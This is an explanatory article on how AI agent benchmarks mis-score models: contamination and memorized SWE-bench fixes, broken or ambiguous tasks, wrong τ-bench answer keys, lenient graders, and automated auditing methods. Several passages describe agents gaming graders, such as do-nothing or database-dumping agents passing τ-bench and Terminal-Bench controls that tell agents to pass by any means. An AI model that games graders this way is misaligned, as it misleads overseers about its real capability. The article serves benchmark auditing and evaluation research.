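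A model may also reproduce an answer from its training data. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, as are the release notes that describe them. GPT-5.2's success on the 31 nearly impossible tasks was OpenAI's first sign of contamination in its own models. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, GPT-5.2 could not solve only the other 51, and its highest possible score was about 90 percent instead of 84.

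OpenAI then tested how much several models remembered. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each task, and had it question another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A separate model judged how much task-specific information came out, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand:

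- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about Django's login code, along with the task's ID. It produced the exact condition that the developers had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It reproduced details of the issue and the new pattern for checking usernames, with the line numbers of the change.

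All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce specific details for at least some tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had seen little sign of contamination. When told which files to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.87 percent of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23 percent of later ones.

These conversations prove that the models saw benchmark problems in training, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task. Remembering a fix also helps much less on a sound task, which a strong agent can often solve anyway, than on one whose instruction omits the required function name. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew what the underspecified tests required.

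Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization affected Mythos Preview's results. A Claude model rated each patch for signs of memorization, such as copied code or distinctive comments, and Anthropic excluded the tasks with high ratings, which were 8 to 15 percent of each SWE-bench variant. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points before the exclusions, so Anthropic concluded that memorization didn't explain the improvement.

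That is good evidence that the newer model is more capable, but weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview passed the flawed tasks. When Anthropic put the excluded tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, which Anthropic says is consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder ones. A detector for copied code could also miss a patch in which the model used only a memorized function or parameter name.

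### The mid-2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder suite from the data company Scale AI. Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pro's fixes average 107 lines of code across four files, compared with about 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original SWE-bench. The tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licenses, which restrict how others may reuse the code and were meant to keep the tasks out of training data. OpenAI found some contamination in Pro too, but less often than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

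The best score on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In mid-2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the code and the ability to run tests investigated each task repeatedly, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

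Both numbers could be too low, since neither path covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag. The two paths also led to different conclusions about some of the causes, and the engineers more often found several problems in one task.

Pro had the same two main faults as Verified, overly strict tests and instructions that leave out requirements. Other tasks had misleading instructions. In one, the agent must turn entries in a table of contents into text. The examples in the instructions show one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

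The remaining category was low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. Tasks with such tests count as broken but are easier to pass, which helps explain how the top score got above 70 percent.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Flawed tasks found | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Score for passing every other task and no flawed one | 83.6% | 72.6% or 65.9% |
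| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Low-coverage tests can't explain the whole gap on Pro. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose the low-coverage label more often than any other. If those tasks were all among the 34.1 percent they called broken, the other 24.7 percent had flaws that could block correct work, and the ceiling would be about 75 percent. On the agents' review path, the same label applied to 4.1 percent of tasks, which gives a ceiling of about 77 percent. Mythos 5 scored 4 to 5 points above these ceilings, a difference of roughly 26 to 37 tasks. It must have passed at least that many tasks whose flaws should have stopped it, and more if it failed any sound ones.

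Guesswork and memory may explain this too. Reviewers may also have called a task broken when a capable agent could work out the requirement from nearby code, although OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code to rule out such cases.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Its explanation applies to every SWE-bench benchmark. People write issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the description, code and tests don't necessarily form a self-contained evaluation task.

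### Passing patches that are wrong

OpenAI's audits mainly concerned correct solutions that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues instead looked for wrong solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-ABS, a system that writes stricter tests in two stages.

First, a language model reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes additional tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message. Next, SWE-ABS traces which lines of nearby code affect the patch or depend on it, and the model writes more tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

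In the second stage, a model makes altered copies of the reference solution, called mutants, with subtle mistakes that the original tests don't catch. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, SWE-ABS adds a test to catch it. If the new tests reject a mutant that works as well as the reference, SWE-ABS loosens the test responsible. The new tests rejected a previously passing patch in 198 tasks before the second stage and in 251 after it.

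Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents on the public leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

One of the tasks, django-10973, concerns how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The requested change puts the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed even though they fail when the password is a number.

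This new test arguably repeats the fault OpenAI found in the old ones. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the idea of testing them comes from the reference solution. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on how much care a reader expects beyond what the issue literally requests.

The team checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that those for 53 tasks were tied too closely to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent. Leaving the 53 tasks out reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2 percent of the patches. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, such as a patch that handles the main case but misses an exception. A false-pass share of 15 to 20 percent therefore seems plausible for these agents,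 but the estimate depends on the team's judgment of what each issue required.

The result also depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. UTBoost, an earlier tool for strengthening tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1 percent.

SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests were no better. When Yu and colleagues applied the same method to 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

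For the newest models, false passes could matter more than false fails. Dong and colleagues report that stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the median leading agent's passing patches. If the tests rejected the same share of Mythos 5's passing patches, about 17 points of its 95.5 percent score would be false passes, almost four times its recorded failure rate of 4.5 percent. But neither team tested Mythos 5, and a stronger model may leave fewer gaps in its patches.

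### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass even strict tests and still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers. To measure this, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) review 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests wrongly reject good patches. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reviewers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

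After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness toward human work, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When METR counted every patch rated more than 80 percent ready as a success, the adjusted scores were still about half the automated test scores.

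This gap is larger than the false-pass rate because some of the objections were only about style, and a working patch is correct on SWE-bench even if its style is poor. The mix of objections also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

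The models could not revise their patches, but METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that contributors supply tests. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a new patch, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes from years before.

Across the five models, scores under maintainer review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer grows as agents improve.

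## What did audits of customer-service, web and desktop benchmarks find?

Customer-service, web and desktop benchmarks check what the agent leaves behind, which may be a database, a file, a web page or a short answer. The task writer has to decide in advance which end states count as correct. Coding benchmarks run their tests on a frozen copy of a project, but some of these suites send the agent to live websites, which can change after the task is written.

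### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

The answer key for each τ-bench task is a list of reference actions written by the task's author. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and published corrections to the keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

Some answer keys were plainly wrong. In one task, a customer rebooks a group trip as separate reservations because the airline accepts only one travel certificate per reservation. The instruction names Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, but the key lists bookings for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, so an agent that books the right people fails.

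Other answer keys contradicted the airline policy in the agent's prompt. The policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. In one task, the customer complains about a delay but wants to keep the flight. The key still requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

Ambiguous requests have more than one right answer. In one task, a customer asks for the second-cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco, and two itineraries qualify, but the answer key lists only one. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones left out necessary details. In one of their examples, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file.

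Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, which keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, also excludes tasks that refer to past dates. No agent can book a flight for a day that has already passed in the simulated world.

A correct agent can still pass despite some of the 24 flaws. If every flaw prevented a pass, the airline ceiling would be 52 percent, but Cuadron and colleagues put it at roughly 70 percent for the airline tasks and 92 percent for retail. The best score on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which covers all 50 tasks, is 58.8 percent, or about 29 tasks, so the top agent must have passed at least three flawed ones. Some corrections don't change whether an agent passes. One deletes two flight searches and a calculation from the answer key, none of which changes the database.

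A few of the corrections are debatable. In one task, a customer says that the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the old answer key, the agent leaves the reservation unchanged, but in the new one it looks up the booking and then cancels it. A real airline might prefer an agent that doesn't cancel based only on the customer's claim.

Even so, a separate audit supports the overall count. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that almost every agent failed, asked language models whether each run deserved to pass, and then checked the tasks by hand. They found 25 flawed airline tasks: nine with answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. The earlier audit had found many of the same problems, but they learned about it only after finishing their own.

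The flaws also affected which model looked best. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.3 percent, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3. On the version that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, GPT-5 came first with 78.9 percent. It may have gained so much because an agent that follows the policy strictly is marked down most when the answer keys violate that policy. But the team also made the instructions more explicit, which may explain part of the gain.

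Newer suites start with similar problems. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which has 580 customer-service tasks across ten domains, replayed each reference solution automatically and then reviewed every task by hand. The manual review found that 101 tasks (17 percent) needed correction before release.

### Passing without doing the work

Wrong keys mostly make agents look worse than they are. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also looked for flaws that make them look better. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates two requirements:

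- **Task validity** means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. A request for a past date violates this, because even a perfect agent fails.
- **Outcome validity** means that the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved. A test that lets a faulty patch through violates this.

A third part of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether the developers publish confidence intervals and disclose known flaws. Zhu and colleagues applied the full checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, including SWE-bench, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

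In an audit of τ-bench, an agent that ended every conversation immediately without doing anything scored 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent on the same airline tasks. The do-nothing agent succeeds because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome in those cases is an unchanged database.

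Another trivial agent sent the customer the entire contents of the database. It scored 40 percent on the airline tasks and 9.6 percent on retail, because the grader checks only whether the agent's messages contain the required text.

A capable agent can earn the same passes honestly, by looking up the ticket and explaining why it can't give a refund. But the grader can't distinguish that agent from one that crashed or gave the customer a false reason, because on these tasks it detects little besides forbidden changes to the database.

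Correcting the keys doesn't stop the do-nothing agent from passing some tasks. In four of the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the old key included no database changes, so the do-nothing agent could pass while an agent that made the requested change failed. In four others, the correction removed the only database changes from the key, so the do-nothing agent can now pass unless the task also requires particular facts in the agent's messages.

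The checklist missed the benchmark's wrong answer keys. It gave τ-bench full marks for verified answers and solvable tasks because the benchmark's creators had described checking them. Five months later, *SABER* listed its 24 corrections. This kind of checklist can show that someone reviewed the tasks, but finding the errors requires another review.

State checks can also miss a bad procedure that leads to a good result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and uses GPT-5 to judge both the agent's procedure and the final database in τ-bench runs. Model judges make errors too. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a model judge and a database check agreed on 74 percent of 99 retail conversations from τ²-bench. Because most runs passed under both methods, that is only slightly more than the roughly 71 percent agreement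 expected from two unrelated graders with the same pass rates.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, published in July 2026, examined 150 runs that benchmark graders had marked as failures. In these runs, agents operated websites or desktop software. The runs came from five benchmarks that had released screenshots and full records of each step.

The researchers checked whether each failure was real. They counted a verdict as wrong if the grader had rejected a completed task or if the task was impossible in the environment provided. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labeled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Those 104 included every run on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. Where the two human groups agreed, their label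 was final, and a majority vote settled disagreements between them. For the other 46 runs, the researchers kept the label that both models had chosen.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3 percent, were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent:

| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
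| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

The interval accounts for the small sample but not for mistakes or disagreements among the annotators, which were considerable. On the 104 runs that all four annotators labeled, Claude called 7.7 percent of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups called 20.2 percent wrong. The models also found fewer cases of rejected correct work when they had no screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 8 instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

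The audit sampled only failures, so it can't show how often these benchmarks pass bad work. The checklist study provides some of that information for WebArena and OSWorld.

### Why the graders fail in different ways

**WebArena** runs copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and many of its tasks require the agent to answer a question. All five wrong verdicts in the audit came from matching the agent's answer against an expected text. In one, the agent had to find which of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five posts, but the grader failed it because the answer wasn't in the expected form.

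WebArena also uses a language model to grade some answers, and that judge can be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues describe a question that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, for which the expected answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the judge accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies to questions that have no answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such errors raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. Errors from strict matching and lenient judging may partly cancel out in WebArena's average score, but individual tasks are still graded incorrectly.

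**AssistantBench** tests whether agents can look things up on the open web. All five of its wrong verdicts came from broken tasks, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors) or search engines that no longer worked. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and met a CAPTCHA. A more flexible grader wouldn't have helped, because the agent never had an answer to submit.

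**OSWorld** checks the state of the computer after the run, so its grader has to allow for different ways of doing the same job. In 8 of the 57 audited failures, the agent had reached a valid result that the check didn't cover. Another task asked for the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. These runs came from OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition for which developers now report scores, so some errors remained after the revision.

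Earlier, Zhu and colleagues had found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because the websites they used had changed. The graders looked for particular elements in a page's code, and the redesigned pages no longer had them. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 tasks are 28 percent of 46, the agent could have lost that much only if it did all 13 correctly.

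OSWorld can also pass agents that cause damage. Its scripts check only the parts of the machine that matter for the task, so an agent could complete the job, delete an unrelated file and still pass. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would catch an unwanted change there, but it also rejects harmless differences. For example, the answer key for one airline task required a booking with no checked bags, although adding three free ones was equally acceptable.

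**WorkArena** tests office work in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage requests and records. Its grader checks specific records and fields, and the audit found no grading errors among 24 failures. This is probably because a task such as filling in a form has a single correct end state, however the agent reaches it. The agent also doesn't depend on outside websites that might change or block it.

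That result is encouraging, but with only 24 runs, the true share of wrong verdicts could be as high as about 14 percent. If wrong verdicts were equally common in all five benchmarks, there would be about a 6 percent chance that at least one would show none. And if these agents rarely completed WorkArena tasks, its checks had few chances to reject correct work. In one of the real failures, an agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

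### False fails, false passes and results that change

The same kind of flaw can affect agents differently, depending on what they do:

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the verdict | Can it change between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Wrong passenger names in τ-bench | False fail, or a false pass if the agent makes the same mistake | Yes, if the agent acts differently |
| Only one of several valid outcomes accepted | Second-cheapest flight in τ-bench, alternative solutions in OSWorld | False fail | Yes, if the agent chooses differently |
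| Strict text matching | List of book posts in WebArena | False fail | Yes, if the agent words its answer differently |
| Blocked or dead website | CAPTCHA in AssistantBench | Fail, because the task is impossible | Yes, if the block comes and goes |
| Redesigned web page | Chrome tasks in OSWorld | False fail | Rarely, until someone repairs the grader |
| Unchanged database counts as success | Refused refunds in τ-bench | False pass for an agent that does nothing | Not for an agent that always does nothing |
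| Lenient model judge | 53 minutes accepted for 63 in WebArena | False pass | Yes, if the judge's verdict varies |

In coding benchmarks, the instruction and the code are the same every time, so most variation between runs comes from the agent. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can word the same request differently each time. If the instruction is ambiguous, the customer may lead the agent to the expected outcome in one conversation and to another reasonable outcome in the next.

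An agent can pass a task with a wrong key on some runs and fail it on others. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on the airline tasks with and without those that have wrong keys. The scores imply that 16 tasks had wrong keys. One version of the agent attempted each of these tasks five times and passed 15 of the 80 runs, but it passed none of the tasks all five times.

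Changes to live websites can also break a benchmark's tasks and lower its ceiling after release. A newer model may therefore face more broken tasks than an older one did a year earlier, so it may be better even if the two get the same score.

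## How can a broken task be told from a hard one?

A pass rate of 0 percent across all agents doesn't show whether a task is too hard for today's agents, impossible for anyone, or solvable but with a grader that rejects correct work.

Benchmark builders want low pass rates so that a new test leaves room for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends a starting score of 0.1 to 10 percent for leading models. But choosing tasks because agents fail them also selects for broken ones. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 tasks, 100 of which are impossible to pass, and today's agents all fail 180 of the 900 sound ones. If the builders keep only the 280 tasks that no agent passed, 36 percent of the benchmark is broken. If better agents failed only 45 of the sound tasks, the broken share would be 69 percent.

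To keep pass rates down, some contributors may also make their graders so strict that even an expert's correct solution can fail. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, names this as a major source of defects.

### What control runs show

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, from September 2026, uses the production record of Terminal-Bench 3 to find out what a pass rate of zero means. The record covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. About three quarters of the runs are ordinary attempts by agents, and the rest are controls, which test the task itself:

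| Control | Runs | Result that exposes a fault | What the opposite result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the author's reference solution | 1,605 | It fails, so the solution, grader or environment is broken | The grader may still reject other correct solutions |
| Submit nothing | 1,309 | It passes, so the grader gives credit for no work | The grader may still accept poor work |
| Tell an agent to pass by any available means | 4,668 | It passes without doing the task, so the grader has a weakness | Another agent may find a weakness that this one missed |

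The reference run is the most important control for a task that nobody passes, but it tests the grader only with the solution the task's author had in mind. All 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified had passed this control, including the pylint task whose tests require a function name that the instruction doesn't give. A second solution, written by someone who had read only the instruction, would test the grader much better.

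One passing reference run is also weak evidence that a grader is consistent. If the grader rejects correct work half the time, one run still has a 50 percent chance of passing, and two runs have a 25 percent chance of both passing.

When graders award points, grading the reference solution can show how close to full marks a perfect agent could get. On *FrontierPhysics*, the task authors' materials score 96.2 percent on average, so an agent that matched the experts would still seem to fall a little short of full marks.

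Some tasks come with separate evidence that a solution exists. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests whether models can find bugs in open-source software, and uses only programs with at least one confirmed vulnerability. The best model found a bug in 60 of the 77 challenges, and no model found one in 13. Those 13 failures are better evidence of difficulty than most, because each program was known to contain a bug.

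### Sorting 125 tasks that no agent passed

In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, 125 tasks had no honest pass, meaning that no ordinary agent run had passed. The researchers put each of these tasks through a fixed series of checks and classified it by the first one that applied:

| Check, in order | Tasks | What the maintainers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 | Repair the solution, grader or environment |
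| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 | Fix the environment and run the agents again |
| Agents can pass only through a weakness in the grader | 4 | Redesign or remove the task |
| The reference solution ran at least once and always passed | 78 | Keep the task as a candidate for real difficulty |
| None of the above | 21 | Leave the question open until there is more evidence |

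The order affects the counts. A task with a broken reference solution and an unreliable environment appears only in the first row, so the table doesn't show how common each fault is.

Two of the tasks have a pass rate of 0 percent, but only the results for `iron-codex` are evidence of what agents can do. Agents failed it in all 33 attempts, with a median output of about 275,000 tokens (word fragments) per failed run. Its reference solution passes, and infrastructure problems did not cause most of the failures. All 18 attempts at the other task, `pipeline-tied-weights`, ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

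The 26 tasks in the first three rows have a demonstrated fault. The 21 in the last row have no recorded passing reference run, but they could be sound tasks that nobody checked properly. Between 21 and 38 percent of the zeros can't be used as evidence about agents, depending on how many of those 21 tasks are broken. The share could be higher if the graders for some of the other 78 tasks reject valid alternative solutions.

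Of the 78 surviving tasks, 25 have at least two passing reference runs, and the researchers offer these as a stricter, more trustworthy set. The other 53 have one run each, so they are left out for lack of evidence, not because new faults were found.

The classification involved some judgment. On 53 disputed runs, an automatic panel of judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority agreed with human labels only 41 times. At least 7 unanimous verdicts therefore contradicted the human label, so agreement among the judges is weak evidence that they are right. Other checks were more reassuring. A deliberate attempt to overturn twelve selected labels changed none of them, and changing the threshold for infrastructure failures reclassified only one to three tasks.

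Even a sound task may not test what its author intended. An agent might spend its whole run installing software and never reach the difficult part. The researchers have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that could help. It would give agents small, planned hints and keep everything else the same. If supplying one missing detail turns failure into success, the instruction probably left something out, as with the function name in the pylint task. If agents need a lot of guidance, the task is more likely to be hard.

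### What pass rates reveal about rejected tasks

The record also includes 555 submissions that never became part of the benchmark. A language model read the review discussions and assigned each submission one main reason for rejection:

| Reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Grader too closely tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
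| Broken or inconsistent setup | 18% |
| Grader that agents can satisfy without doing the task | 41% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Too easy | 64% |

The first three rows have similar pass rates, so a low pass rate is a good reason to inspect a task but doesn't identify the problem. Inspecting only tasks with low pass rates would also miss many with weak graders, because agents pass those fairly often.

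When at least one agent has passed a task, the effort it took is another clue to whether the task is hard or broken. The researchers compared the successful run with the fewest output tokens on each of 346 such tasks. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed, about twice the 12,388 for tasks they passed more often. If rarely passed tasks were mostly easy tasks with erratic graders, successful runs on them would probably not take so much more work. But token counts also depend on how wordy a model is and which harness it uses, and the other 125 tasks have no successful runs to measure.

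### An auditor that reads the task files

People can find flaws in a task by reading its instruction, tests and environment, but that takes expertise and time. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI-agent tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including coding, medical and safety tests.

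One agent downloads the benchmark and puts each task's files in a standard form. A second agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, then reads the files and looks for three kinds of problem: an unclear instruction, an environment that conflicts with the instruction, and a grader that is too strict, too lenient or wrong. This agent has to cite the file that supports each finding and suggest a repair.

To keep ambiguity separate from difficulty, the auditor imagines giving only the instruction to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. It then rates the task:

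- **0, no issue:** the instruction is clear enough, even if the work is very hard.
- **1, minor:** a competent developer could work out what the tests want, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose another reasonable interpretation.
- **2, major:** no amount of expertise makes up for the missing or misleading information, or the tests don't match the instruction.

The auditor found major issues in 25.7 percent of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent. Major issues were least common in math (13.2 percent) and coding (14.1 percent) and most common in safety tests (42.2 percent).

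The number of flawed tasks found in a benchmark depends heavily on whether minor issues are included. On SWE-bench Pro, the auditor found major issues in 85 of the 731 tasks and minor issues in another 142. The flagged share is 12 percent with major issues alone and 31 percent with both, and only the higher figure is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the auditor flagged 57 of the 500 tasks, 21 of them for major issues. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only 138 tasks and found 82 of them flawed.

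Those counts come from reading the task files alone. The auditor can also read records of agents' runs, which may reveal a missing program or a website that has changed. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on eight benchmarks. The auditor generally found more major issues when it had the run records. On average, it had rated only about half of those issues as major from the task files alone.

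### How often the auditor is wrong

Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with flaws that others had identified, and reviewed samples of its findings by hand. In the table, a strict match means the auditor found the same underlying problem. The figure after the slash also counts partial matches.

| Comparison | Findings confirmed (strict / loose) | Known flaws found (strict / loose) |
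|---|---|---|
| Repairs by Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers | 58.3% / 70.8% | 66.7% / 81.0% |
| BixBench (computational biology) | 50.0% / 71.4% | 62.5% / 79.2% |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 40.7% / 51.9% | 83.3% / 91.7% |
| Hand review of 56 major findings on 12 benchmarks | 73% / 91% | not measured |
| Hand review of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified | 92% / 96% | not measured |

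The Terminal-Bench comparison is the most independent, because the maintainers chose their repairs without seeing the audit. Of the 21 flaws they repaired, the auditor found 14 by the strict standard. The 58.3 percent in that row is probably too low, since the maintainers may have missed some real flaws. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks outside the maintainers' list, confirming eight and partly confirming another.

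These results are good enough for choosing which tasks people should check first, but not for deleting tasks automatically. By the strict standard, about a quarter of the major findings in the larger hand review were wrong or only partly right. The auditor also missed a third of the flaws the maintainers identified, so a task with no findings may still be broken. Auditing a 500-task benchmark costs only about $300, though, at about $0.60 per task.

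Reading the run records could bias the auditor, because it might treat an agent's failure as evidence that the task is flawed. Wang and colleagues tested this by checking whether the tasks it flagged were mainly those the agent had failed. On most of the benchmarks, it also flagged a noticeable number that the agent had passed, so it was not simply relabeling failures as flaws. An agent's failure could still make the auditor more likely to flag a task.

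*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) groups this tool with other audits that read task files, and separates them from audits that check whether the grader's verdict matches what happened. A grader may look correct in the task files and still reject a correct result, so one kind of audit can't replace the other.

### What patterns of passes can reveal

Another approach needs only a table of which agents passed which tasks. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses such a table to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the simplest version, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

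P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. An agent two units above that difficulty passes 88 percent of the time, and one two units below it passes 12 percent of the time.

Stronger agents should pass every task more often than weaker ones. If weak agents pass a task and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. Some τ-bench airline tasks could produce this pattern because their faulty answer keys rewarded doing nothing.

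Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this idea into a test for wrong keys. They use a version with four parameters for each question:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance that a very weak model gives the answer in the key, d is the chance that an extremely strong model does, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A sound but difficult question has a high b and a d near 1, because a strong enough model would get it right. If the key is wrong, d should be low. Land and Bikel flag a question if d = 0 fits its data better than d = 1.

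The method was tested on the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 multiple-choice questions. After questions with no single best answer were set aside, 95 percent of the 200 most strongly flagged questions had wrong answer keys. That figure relies on another language model's judgment, since checking every question by hand was impractical. The method also needs many different models. With only seven, the share of correct flags among the top 100 fell from 98 to 71 percent.

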